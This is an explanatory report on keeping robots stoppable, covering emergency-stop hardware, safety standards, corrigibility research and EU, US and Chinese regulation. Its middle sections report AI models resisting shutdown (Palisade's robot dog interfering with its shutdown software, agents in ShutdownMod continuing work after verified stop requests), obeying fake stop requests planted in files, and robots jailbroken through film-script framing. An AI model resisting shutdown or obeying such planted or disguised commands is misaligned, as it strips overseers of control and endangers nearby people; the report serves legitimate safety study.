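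Financial markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to each other's sales. The exchange running one important market automatically paused trading for five seconds, which helped to end the fall. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that can pause both, and deaths can't be reversed the way a fall in share prices can.

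Fast weapons can escalate a conflict if they fire back at whoever attacked, especially if they can mistake a warning shot, a collision or a faulty sensor reading for an attack. A ship's gun that only shoots down missiles doesn't pose this danger, because it gives the other side's machines no new attack to respond to. The danger would become serious if rival forces deployed retaliatory weapons close together, let them fire without approval, and gave them enough range or explosive power to draw in other units. Requiring slower retaliation would remove much of the risk, but commanders may resist it for fear of losing to a faster enemy.

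This argument applies only to weapons. Household robots might block each other in a corridor, and factory arms might collide, but nothing would lead them to respond with greater force.

AI could also help start a nuclear war without robots. A computer science professor quoted in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP story, warns that AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, by hacking early warning systems". The Senate's proposed ban on using AI in launch decisions wouldn't prevent this, because people would still make the decision, but based on false information.

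### Why send humanoids?

Foundation's Sankaet Pathak thinks robots like his are the wrong thing to fear. Interviewed for Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), he said that an AI out to destroy humanity would use drones or nuclear weapons rather than send 100,000 humanoids, according to Investor.bg. He considers "AI terrorism" a more immediate danger, meaning people misusing widely available models for cyberattacks, disinformation or arming consumer drones. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* adds that he thinks AI that can rewrite its own directives and copy itself without large computing centres is "three, four, maybe five hops away".

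Pathak sells humanoids to armies, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he is right as far as killing is concerned. Ukraine can launch more drones in five days than the number of humanoids that manufacturers worldwide shipped in nine months. Humanoids are also a slow and expensive way to deliver explosives.

His objection is weaker against the other arguments. An AI that destroyed humanity with nuclear weapons would soon lose the electricity and spare parts that people had supplied, unless robots could take over the work. Someone staging a coup wants to capture the capital intact. Pathak himself defends armed humanoids by arguing that they can carry out a precise mission while sparing civilians and infrastructure, which is what a plotter would need. According to Hiru News, he envisions a ground force of hundreds of thousands of them as a deterrent to war.

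For now, such a force is far more than his company can build. Foundation's San Francisco site can make at most 500 robots a year, so 100,000 would take 200 years. At the 40,000 a year that Foundation wants to reach by the end of 2027, it would take two and a half years.

The robots' need for electricity is another weakness. The next Phantom will have a three-kilowatt-hour battery and run for about six hours, so it will use about 500 watts on average. Keeping 100,000 of them working around the clock would take at least 50 megawatts. If people cut off that supply, the robots would stop within hours unless they had captured another source. Cutting the power would therefore be a strong defence against an AI system trying to run a country without people. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, and because a coup can be decided that quickly, the same defence would be weaker against one.

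## How can a robot be built to stay stoppable?

Cutting the electricity supply would stop an army of humanoids within hours, which is too slow for someone whose fingers are trapped in a robot's hand. Factories have long relied on a stop switch that works whatever the machine's software is doing. Researchers have also proposed ways to design or train a machine so that it has no reason to interfere with its switch. The switch is far better tested than these methods and would be enough for most robots in use today, but it is less adequate for a robot that falls over when it loses power.

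### A circuit the software cannot alter

The red emergency stop button on a factory machine is part of an electrical loop. While the loop is closed, its current holds a pair of relays shut, which lets power through to the motors. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart and breaks the loop. The relays then spring open, the motors lose power, and springs clamp the brakes on. A cut wire has the same effect, so most faults in the circuit stop the machine. The button stays down until somebody releases it, and even then the machine stays off until a person restarts it.

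The computer that controls the robot's movements may detect that the loop is open but can't close it. In many newer machines, a separate safety controller replaces the relays, so the stop depends partly on software. That software has one small job, so it's practical to test thoroughly, and the arrangement is sound as long as the AI model can't change it. A stop button in a phone app offers much less protection if its signal goes through the same computer as the model.

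A mobile robot can't trail a cable to a stop button on the wall. It can have a button on its body, but a person has to come within reach of its arms to press it. A wireless button works from a distance. It sends a continuous signal, and the robot stops if it loses that signal, so radio interference will sometimes halt the robot needlessly. Designers of the Ukrainian drones made the opposite choice, because a drone that stopped whenever it lost its link would be useless under jamming.

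IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- Category 0: the motors lose power immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt.
- Category 1: the machine uses its motors to come to rest, and then they lose power.
- Category 2: the machine uses its motors to come to rest, and they stay powered.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause because the machine can resume quickly, but it leaves the motors powered and under the control system, so they could move again.

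### Limits on speed, force and distance

An emergency stop helps only if someone presses it in time, so designers also limit what a robot can do before then. An industrial robot's hand is customarily limited to 0.25 metres per second while a technician programs the arm from close by. At that speed, it travels 12.5 centimetres in the half second that a person may need to react. The energy of a collision is proportional to the square of the speed, so the hand also hits with one sixteenth of the energy it would have at one metre per second.

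ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. The limit is 140 newtons for a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons for the face. These figures come from tests with healthy adults, so they are a poor guide to what a toddler or a frail person can withstand. They are also meant for blunt contact, so a robot holding a kitchen knife could stay well within the limits and still cause a deep cut.

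A robot can also be made to stop before anyone can reach it. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to detect a person and another 0.4 seconds to stop its hand, which is moving at one metre per second. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. The hand travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and about 0.2 metres while braking, so the robot has to react when the person is at least 1.1 metres away. That is practical in a warehouse, but in a narrow kitchen the robot would hardly ever move.

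### When cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting power makes a machine safe only if it stays put without power. A bolted arm with brakes does, and a robot dog can sink to the floor from a low height. A humanoid stands by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power immediately (a category 0 stop) makes it fall. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall pivoted at its feet and toppled, its head would hit the floor at about seven metres per second. A real humanoid would crumple at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still land on the person who pressed the stop button.

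*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem for an AI system ordered to shut down while it is putting up a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to take down what it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

A humanoid therefore needs a category 1 stop that, for example, lowers it to its knees before the motors lose power. This requires working balance software, sensors and motors. If the robot is misbehaving because one of them has failed, the controlled stop may fail too. A timer outside the main computer can limit the damage by cutting the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the robot has reached the floor. The timer would also stop the robot if its model did something else during those two seconds.

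A robot that has to balance can fall over when its power is cut, and makers have handled this in different ways. In 2025, Agility Robotics announced a separate safety controller for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, and a category 1 stop, which cuts power only after the robot has stopped moving. The company has also had Digit work in areas closed off from people. 1X made its home robot NEO soft and light, at about 30 kilograms, to reduce the harm from a fall. Other companies put a humanoid's upper body on a wheeled base, which normally stays upright without power but can't climb stairs. The International Organization for Standardization is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, because the older standards for robot arms are largely based on the assumption that a machine without power won't fall over.

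How a robot should stop also depends on what it is holding. Factory grippers usually keep their hold when the power fails, so that they don't drop the load. A home robot carrying a pan of hot oil should do the same, but a hand that has closed on someone's fingers should let go. Since a power cut has the same effect on the hand in both cases, one compromise is a hand that holds on without power but that a person can pull open.

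### Safety that doesn't depend on the AI being right

Barez argues that a robot shouldn't rely on a chatbot's logic to decide whether it is safe to swing a heavy arm near someone's face. He and his colleagues found that AI-controlled robots refused openly malicious commands such as "hit that person", but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device.

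He proposes safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. These layers are useful because they work without anyone having to identify what went wrong. The same brake stops a robot that has misjudged a kettle, one that a stranger has tricked and one that is resisting shutdown.

Separate safety layers can also greatly reduce risk. If a model makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 attempts and an independent layer misses one in 1,000 of those movements, someone is at risk only once in a million attempts. This holds only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If both use the same camera, a tea towel over the lens disables both. A simple laser scanner that treats every large object as a person is a better second layer because it needs neither the camera nor the ability to tell people from objects.

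Exclusion zones don't suit every job. A robot that helps someone out of a bath has to touch them, so its maker would have to replace the zone with strict limits on speed and force. Those limits would prevent a crushing grip but not a bad decision, such as letting go when the person is halfway out.

### Giving the robot less to do

A maker can also limit a robot's scope, most simply with a fixed list of tasks. If ordinary software checks the list, a robot that accepts only "fold the laundry" and "clear the table" can refuse a request to cook, however cleverly someone phrases it. The list restricts requests, but the model still chooses the movements, so a robot clearing the table could knock over a candle.

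Limits on where a robot can go work best when a separate controller enforces them. Keeping a robot out of the kitchen prevents it from scalding anyone with a kettle, and keeping it away from the stairs prevents it from falling down them onto a child. A robot's location is also easier to check than its planned actions, since the controller needs only the robot's position.

Limiting how long a robot can run also limits how long an unnoticed error can continue. For example, a timer could cut the robot's power after 30 minutes unless a person renewed its permission. A deadline can also help when a machine can't be sure it has finished its task. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes a machine whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. Even after making a million, it can't be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it keeps using resources to improve the odds.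 Similarly, a household robot might spend all night checking that the doors are locked. The paper suggests that a goal with a deadline may be much less prone to this problem.

Human approval is most valuable for acts that nobody can undo, such as throwing away papers, giving medicine or mixing cleaning chemicals. If only ten of a robot's 10,000 daily movements involved such acts, its owner could reasonably approve all ten. But if the robot's model decides which acts are irreversible, a mistake could let the robot carry one out without approval. It is safer to build some approvals into the house, for example with a stove that only a person can switch on.

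All these limits make a robot less useful, so owners and makers will be tempted to relax them one at a time. A robot maker could adopt the Pentagon's rule that a substantially changed weapon needs a new review, and retest a laundry robot before an update allowed it to cook.

### Changing what the machine prefers

Soares and colleagues want very capable machines to be *corrigible*, meaning that they tolerate or help people's attempts to correct them or turn them off. A corrigible machine would also avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report a broken stop button, and make sure that any machines it built were corrigible too. Soares and colleagues think restraints are the wrong way to manage a very capable machine, because it might find ways round them. They liken restraints to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that would burn the bread.

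*Utility indifference* tries to achieve part of this by compensating the machine for being shut down. Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people, and wanted the AI to have no reason to seize the detonator. In Soares and colleagues' version, the machine receives a correction when it is shut down, which makes shutdown worth exactly as much as it expected to get if nobody pressed the button. For the patrol robot, a finished round is worth 1, so a shutdown is now worth 1 as well. Leaving the door open gives 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 = 1. Shutting the door on the guard also gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1, but it uses time and battery charge, so the robot leaves the door open.

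Soares and colleagues found serious flaws in utility indifference. The machine won't give up even a little to keep its shutdown system working, so if it wrote the software for a building site's cranes, it wouldn't make them obey the stop button if that took any extra effort. It may also "manage the news" by arranging to be shut down after bad outcomes. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, an average of 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its stop button after tails, the average rises to 10. It still gets 10 for heads, and after tails it is compensated with the average from cases where nobody pressed the button, which is now 10 because those cases are all heads. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists three shutdown proposals that have experimental support, and utility indifference is not among them.

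*Safely interruptible agents* are designed not to learn to avoid being stopped. A cleaning robot that learns from rewards will collect fewer in the hallway if its owner keeps stopping it there, and it may learn to avoid the hallway or the owner. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed ways to make such a robot learn as if it had chosen to stop by itself. The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* reports that one common learning method, Q-learning, already has this property, while another, Sarsa, needs a modification. Q-learning rates an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if it was a forced stop. Cullen and colleagues count this proposal among the three with experimental support, but it gives a robot no reason to keep its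 button working, and it doesn't help if a language model has already learned what a red button does before anyone presses it.

Thornley's proposal drops the assumption that a machine must either prefer one of two prospects or value them equally. Someone torn between a job in Paris and one in Tokyo, for example, will probably still be torn if the Paris job pays ten euros more. Thornley would train machines to lack a preference in this way between runs of different lengths, while still preferring better runs to worse ones of the same length. The machine would pick a run length at random and then do as well as it could in that time. He argues that it would never sacrifice performance to change when it was shut down, so the patrol robot would leave the door open if closing it used any time or charge it needed for the patrol.

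Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple programs that collected coins in a grid where a button could delay shutdown. The method reduces the reward for choosing the same run length repeatedly. With the settings that Cullen and colleagues later used, a program that had chosen the long run four times would get 0.81 times the normal reward for choosing it a fifth time, but 1.23 times for switching to the short run. Because the program can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose at random.

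Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to grids that the programs had never encountered and to language models. A later account, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives results for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written scenarios in which they could give something up to make shutdown more likely to happen later rather than sooner. Training cut the average probability that they would do so from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. This is real progress on a kind of choice that the training didn't include, but a stop button that worked only 70% of the time would be too unreliable to depend on. The method also works only if the model has to give something up to interfere. When the trained Qwen model could delay shutdown without giving anything up, it showed little preference either way, and a robot like that might block the button about half the time.

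In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose reversing a machine's usual incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown its only final goal. People would put obstacles in its way and remove them once it had done useful work. The obstacles would also serve as tripwires. If a robot worked in a locked room with its shutdown button next door and learned to escape, it would press the button instead of causing trouble. The best-known objection is that the machine might misbehave to make people switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people could respond with a slow shutdown, which leaves the machine running with too little computing power to cause trouble, so misbehaving would be a worse route to its goal than working. This answer is more convincing for a program that makes disturbing pictures than for a robot holding a knife, which could hurt someone before the slow shutdown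 began. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that a machine that shuts itself down as soon as it can is fairly safe but not very useful.

### How much performance is safety worth?

Thorstad argues that methods like Thornley's carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make machines perform worse. For example, a program on a grid might be able to collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that gives it time to reach one worth 4. A conventional program learns to press the button and gets 4. A program trained to be neutral about how long it runs presses it half the time and averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral program would average 51, losing almost half the possible value. If there were ten possible run lengths and only one was valuable, it could lose about 90%. Thorstad compares the neutral program to a man who reasons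 that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues deliberately scored a program's usefulness by how many coins it collected relative to the best possible result for the run length it chose. A program scored on its total would learn to prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. On this measure, their neutral programs did 11% or 18% better than conventional ones in unfamiliar grids, depending on the training method. *Towards shutdownable agents* also reports that the "training tax" is small, since the neutral programs overtook the conventional ones within 10 million steps. These results show that neutrality takes little extra training. They don't answer Thorstad's objection, because the measure leaves out the coins a program gives up by stopping early.

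The loss might be smaller for household and workplace robots than in his example, because people usually decide how long a machine runs. If a warehouse manager sets a robot's shift, the robot doesn't need its own preference for a longer one. The loss would be larger for a robot that had to manage its own time over weeks, such as one maintaining a remote solar farm.

Hardware has a safety tax too. An arm slowed from 1 to 0.25 metres per second takes four times as long over each movement. Factories accept this delay where people work close to robots, and it is easy to measure, so a buyer can decide whether the protection is worth it. The benefit of training a machine's preferences is much harder to measure, since nobody knows how strongly future robots would otherwise resist being stopped. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a high safety tax also gives companies a reason to skip the safety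 measure.

### Rules written for the model

Developers also tell models how to behave. Google DeepMind wrote a "Robot Constitution" for AutoRT, a system it presented in January 2024 that used language models to choose tasks for robots in offices. The rules, partly inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, barred robots from injuring humans or taking on tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. As a backup, the robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a supervisor with a physical off switch kept every working robot in sight.

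In 2025 a DeepMind team had AI models generate such rules from real situations, then tested whether the rules improved a model's judgment of what was acceptable. With the best set, the model agreed with people in 84.3% of cases, more often than with no rules or with human-written rules. But models have trouble applying rules they have been given, as with the load limits in DeepMind's test of physical danger.

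The most extensive recent test of instructions to stop involves software agents, not robots. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents working on programming tasks. They told each model who its trusted operator was and let it stop, postpone, refuse or check the request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. They complied less often in a smaller test that gave them no way to check who had sent the request.

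Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests in files that the models read during their work, where the right response was to ignore them. The results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, show how hard it is to get both right:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Fake requests obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
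| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check, Gemini usually obeyed real requests but also most of the fake ones, while Qwen ignored every fake request and nearly half the real ones. A household robot would face the same difficulty if it heard "stop" from a television. For physical safety, though, a needless pause usually does less harm than a missed emergency, so a sensible design would let anyone stop the robot but only its owner restart it. The main exceptions are when stopping is dangerous, such as when the robot is lifting a patient.

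A signature check doesn't guarantee that a model will stop. In conversations recorded from real software developers, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly done. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the programming benchmarks, most of the models that failed to comply kept working without refusing, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

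### What would have stopped the robot dog?

The language model controlling Palisade's robot dog could interfere with its shutdown because it had time to respond after the button was pressed and had access to the shutdown software. A category 0 stop wired to the motors would have cut their power and ended every trial, whatever the model did. The dog would have sunk to the floor, so it didn't need the controlled stop that a humanoid does.

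Palisade could probably also have kept the robot stoppable by simpler means, either by storing the shutdown program where the model could neither read nor change it or by having a separate timer end the patrol after a few minutes. Limits on speed and force would have made no difference, because the model interfered with the shutdown through software.

Written rules alone are not enough to keep a robot stoppable. In simulation, the model sometimes interfered with shutdown even after an explicit instruction to allow it. A signature check might have helped if the model interfered because it could not confirm that the button was real, but not if it interfered to continue the patrol.

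The methods that change a machine's preferences are harder to judge, because nobody has tried them on the robot dog. An indifferent model would have had no reason to interfere. The same would be true of a model trained by Thornley's method if the training had worked fully, but in small language models it only roughly halved the tendency to interfere. Safe interruptibility concerns what a machine learns from earlier interruptions, so it may not have affected a model that could read the label on the button. A shutdown-seeking model would not have interfered with the button, but it might have abandoned the patrol to press it.

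The wired switch is the best choice for a robot dog on an unimportant patrol, but a poor one for a humanoid carrying someone downstairs, because the humanoid has to put the person down before it loses power. Until it does, the person's safety depends on the robot's software carrying out the stop.

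## What rules limit household and workplace robots?

The European Union, the United States and China have no single law for robots, so their regulators mostly apply rules on machines, consumer goods and accidents. These rules are fairly strict about guards and stop buttons. Europe's general machinery law, for example, requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so a humanoid would break the law if it dropped the person it was carrying when someone pressed its stop button. The rules are much vaguer about the AI model that chooses a robot's movements, and most of them no longer apply once somebody turns the robot into a weapon.

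### Europe's machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers most powered machines with moving parts, including factory robots. Robots put on the market under the old directive before that date can stay on sale.

Under the regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A robot dog that behaved like Palisade's would fail this requirement. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy face three more requirements:

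- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.
- If software makes safety-related decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the data must remain available for a year.

A machine that moves around by itself must work in an enclosed zone, carry sensors that detect people, pets and obstacles, or both. Where relevant, it also needs a function that lets a supervisor monitor it remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when that function is off. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, and designers must avoid monitoring that requires long concentration.

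The limit to a "defined task" is the hardest to apply to a general-purpose robot. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) describes advanced machines that work on defined tasks in structured environments but can learn new actions there. A home robot that accepts any spoken request has no defined task. Its maker could define the task as "household chores", which rules out almost nothing, or list twenty specific chores. The list would protect people better because the maker could test the robot on each chore.

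It is also unclear which robots count as "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't explicitly define the term, and warns that it covers much more than many technologists would assume. An engineer might apply it only to machines that keep learning after they are sold. Many robot models don't learn after sale, because developers freeze them after training and send out updates later.

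The answer affects costs, because an independent body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people. A maker could avoid this assessment by letting a foundation model move the arms while a simple laser scanner and a wired switch keep people safe. The law therefore gives makers a reason to use the separate safety layers that Barez recommends. But it also means that nobody outside the company necessarily has to check the model that moves the arms, even when it controls where the robot pours boiling water.

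The regulation has a safeguard against autonomy creep that resembles the Pentagon's rule on modified weapons. Anyone who changes a machine after its sale must carry out a new conformity assessment if the manufacturer didn't foresee the change and it creates a danger that calls for new protective measures. The rule covers changes to software as well as hardware, but not updates that the manufacturer planned. Those belong in the original risk assessment, along with any intended growth in the machine's autonomy. A company that had planned for "new skills" in general terms might therefore argue that its laundry robot could start cooking without a new assessment.

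### Human oversight and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a more direct requirement for human control. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is going wrong
- stay aware of the human tendency to trust a machine too much
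- interpret the system's output correctly, and ignore, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The amount of oversight Article 14 requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a robot with a human on the loop could comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and scope of these duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and some police work, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

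It also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, so that a manufacturer needs one assessment instead of two. EUROGIP adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. For about eighteen months from January 2027, the maker of a new factory robot will have to provide a working emergency stop but will have no specific duty to guard against operators trusting the robot's AI too much.

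Companies also have to decide whether a robot's AI counts as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines on this question, published on 19 May, clarify existing obligations without creating new ones (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026). For products, the answer depends largely on whether the AI is a "safety component". The Omnibus defines this as a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property.

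The Omnibus's preamble excludes pure automation and convenience from the idea of a safety function, so a robot maker might argue that its model only automates chores. But the second half of the definition still seems to fit, because a model that steers strong arms near people endangers them if it fails. Manufacturers can't put off the question until detailed standards exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that they must assess risks now using current technical standards, and also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability.

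The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system for military and civilian use, the Act still covers it.

### Is a home robot a household appliance?

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. The preamble gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi, and a robot vacuum cleaner is much like it. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* does include robotic lawnmowers. The Commission's guide to the older directive explains the difference by limiting "household appliances" to those used for housekeeping jobs such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A humanoid robot that both washed dishes and mowed the lawn would belong in both groups.

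A home humanoid classed as an appliance would still have to be safe, but it would escape the Machinery Regulation's detailed requirements on movement space, correction and supervision. Radio equipment remains directly under the AI Act, so a home robot with Wi-Fi could come under Article 14 of that Act while the factory version came only under machinery law. This would happen only if EU law also required an outside body to assess the home robot. The Commission would do better to treat strong household robots as machinery, since it would make little sense to loosen the rules when a robot moves from trained workers to children.

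### What the standards cover

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set aims, and engineers look to technical standards for the details. In the EU, regulators presume that a company complies with the law if it follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for that purpose. Three international standards matter most for robots:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
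| ISO 10218 (two parts, revised in 2025) | Industrial robots, and the work areas in which companies install them | Consumer, medical, police and military robots |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots that fetch things, carry people or help them move | Industrial, medical and military robots |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids on legs | Household robots |

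The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated force and pressure limits from the earlier specification for robots that work beside people. A revision of ISO 13482 expands the standard's scope from personal care robots to service robots in general, and Compliance Gate already lists it under the broader title.

None of the three includes a test of whether a foundation model can tell a safe movement from a dangerous one. They apply to a robot run by such a model as they do to any other robot, which must limit its force, detect people and stop reliably. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses how AI can be part of a safety function, but it offers guidance, not requirements.

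The standards also divide robots by where they work, but a company can move a foundation model from one setting to another in an afternoon. Rachman and colleagues expect that much of the hardware AI runs in the near future will not be humanoid. An arm on a wheeled base that packed boxes in a factory would come under ISO 10218. If a company used the same arm and model to fetch drinks in a care home, the relevant standard would be ISO 13482. Neither standard would require the company to test the model's judgment about frail people.

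### The United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no regulation written for workplace robots. It regulates them through employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and through rules about machine guards and locking off the power during maintenance. The American industry standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218 and was updated in 2025. The standard is voluntary, but an inspector can use it as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard.

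The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees household robots. It has no mandatory standard for them and doesn't approve them before they go on sale, so 1X can sell NEO to American families without a federal agency first checking how it behaves around a toddler. The UL 3300 standard for consumer and service robots is voluntary. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the commission within 24 hours, and the commission can then seek a recall.

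The most important federal rule on humanoids in 2026, the July import ban, applies to robots based on where their components were made, regardless of how well their stop systems work. State law can be more specific about control, as with Arizona's rule on monitoring delivery robots.

### China

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology directs robot policy and standards, the State Administration for Market Regulation handles product quality and recalls, and the Ministry of Emergency Management oversees workplace safety. China has also issued national versions of ISO 10218 and ISO 13482.

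In early 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework of standards for humanoid robots and "embodied" AI, meaning AI that controls a body. Safety and ethics make up one of its six parts. Experts still have to write or complete the planned standards, so the framework doesn't yet set limits on how hard a humanoid may kick or how close a child may stand. Guidelines published in Shanghai in 2024 call for risk warnings and emergency procedures, but they are voluntary.

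Chinese law already lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker or seller. But that law would have done little for the girl a robot kicked in Xiangyang if the operator's misjudgment, rather than a defect, caused her injury.

### Who pays when the owner gave the order?

Barez identifies three parties who might be responsible when an AI-run robot injures someone: the user who gave the command, the company that built the body and the company that trained the model. He argues that the law on product liability, warranties and consumer protection is untested in such cases, and that companies will favour fast deployment over careful engineering until regulators assign liability.

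A new EU product liability directive partly settles who is liable when a robot causes harm. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Suppose a care worker asks a robot to run a hot bath, and a defect in the robot's AI model leads it to scald a resident, who suffers €100,000 of damage. The resident can claim the full amount from the robot's manufacturer, or from the company that supplied the model if the manufacturer built the model into the robot or agreed to its inclusion. The two companies can then settle how to divide the compensation between them.

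If a defect also caused the injury, the care worker's vague order doesn't reduce what the makers owe the resident. The worker or the care home might also owe her compensation under national negligence law. But if the injured person is the owner who gave the order, a court can reduce the compensation when the owner's carelessness contributed to the injury.

Proving the defect would still be hard, because the robot's choice of temperature cannot be traced to a line of code. The directive allows a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence. But the Machinery Regulation requires data on a robot's safety decisions to remain available for only one year, and only so that authorities can check compliance. An injured person generally has three years to sue,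 so if she waited eighteen months, the most useful record might be gone.

Barez's concern applies more strongly to the United States, where liability depends mainly on state law. Manufacturers are generally liable for defective products and suppliers for defective parts, but courts have disagreed about whether software by itself is a product. An injured employee usually receives workers' compensation and can't sue the employer, but may be able to sue the robot's manufacturer. A company that only trained the model could argue that it provided a service and that the robot maker decided how to use it.

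### One humanoid, from the factory to the army

Suppose a manufacturer sells one model of humanoid to factories, families, an army and a border force. Its legs and hands stay the same throughout, but the rules change with each buyer and use:

| What the humanoid does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Loads parts in a factory | Machinery Regulation | OSHA's general rules |
| Tidies a home | Machinery Regulation or appliance rules | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
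| Carries army supplies, unarmed | Machinery Regulation, if it is the ordinary factory model | Outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| Carries a gun that an operator aims and fires | Outside both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act | No senior review under the directive |
| Selects targets by itself after a software update | Outside both | Senior review before development and again before use, unless exempt |
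| Patrols a border with the gun | Outside the Machinery Regulation if built for police work; the AI Act covers only certain uses | Outside the directive, which doesn't bind Homeland Security |

The unarmed supply robot stays under European machinery law because the regulation exempts only machines "specially designed and constructed" for military or police purposes. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and all other systems that aren't weapons from its directive, which is reasonable because the directive is about choosing targets. An unarmed humanoid could still crush a soldier's hand, but that is a matter for ordinary military safety rules.

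The directive also covers the update that lets the humanoid pick targets, because senior officials must review an autonomous weapon even if it is a modified version of one that wasn't autonomous. On paper, then, the Pentagon can't make a remotely fired humanoid autonomous without someone deciding to do so. The main weakness, as with drones, is the exemption for weapons whose makers and users intend them to wait for a person's decision.

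According to its preamble, Europe's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons to avoid duplicating a directive that already covers them. That directive controls who may acquire and possess firearms, so it covers a rifle mounted on a robot but sets no requirements for the software that aims it. National military rules may fill this gap for armies.

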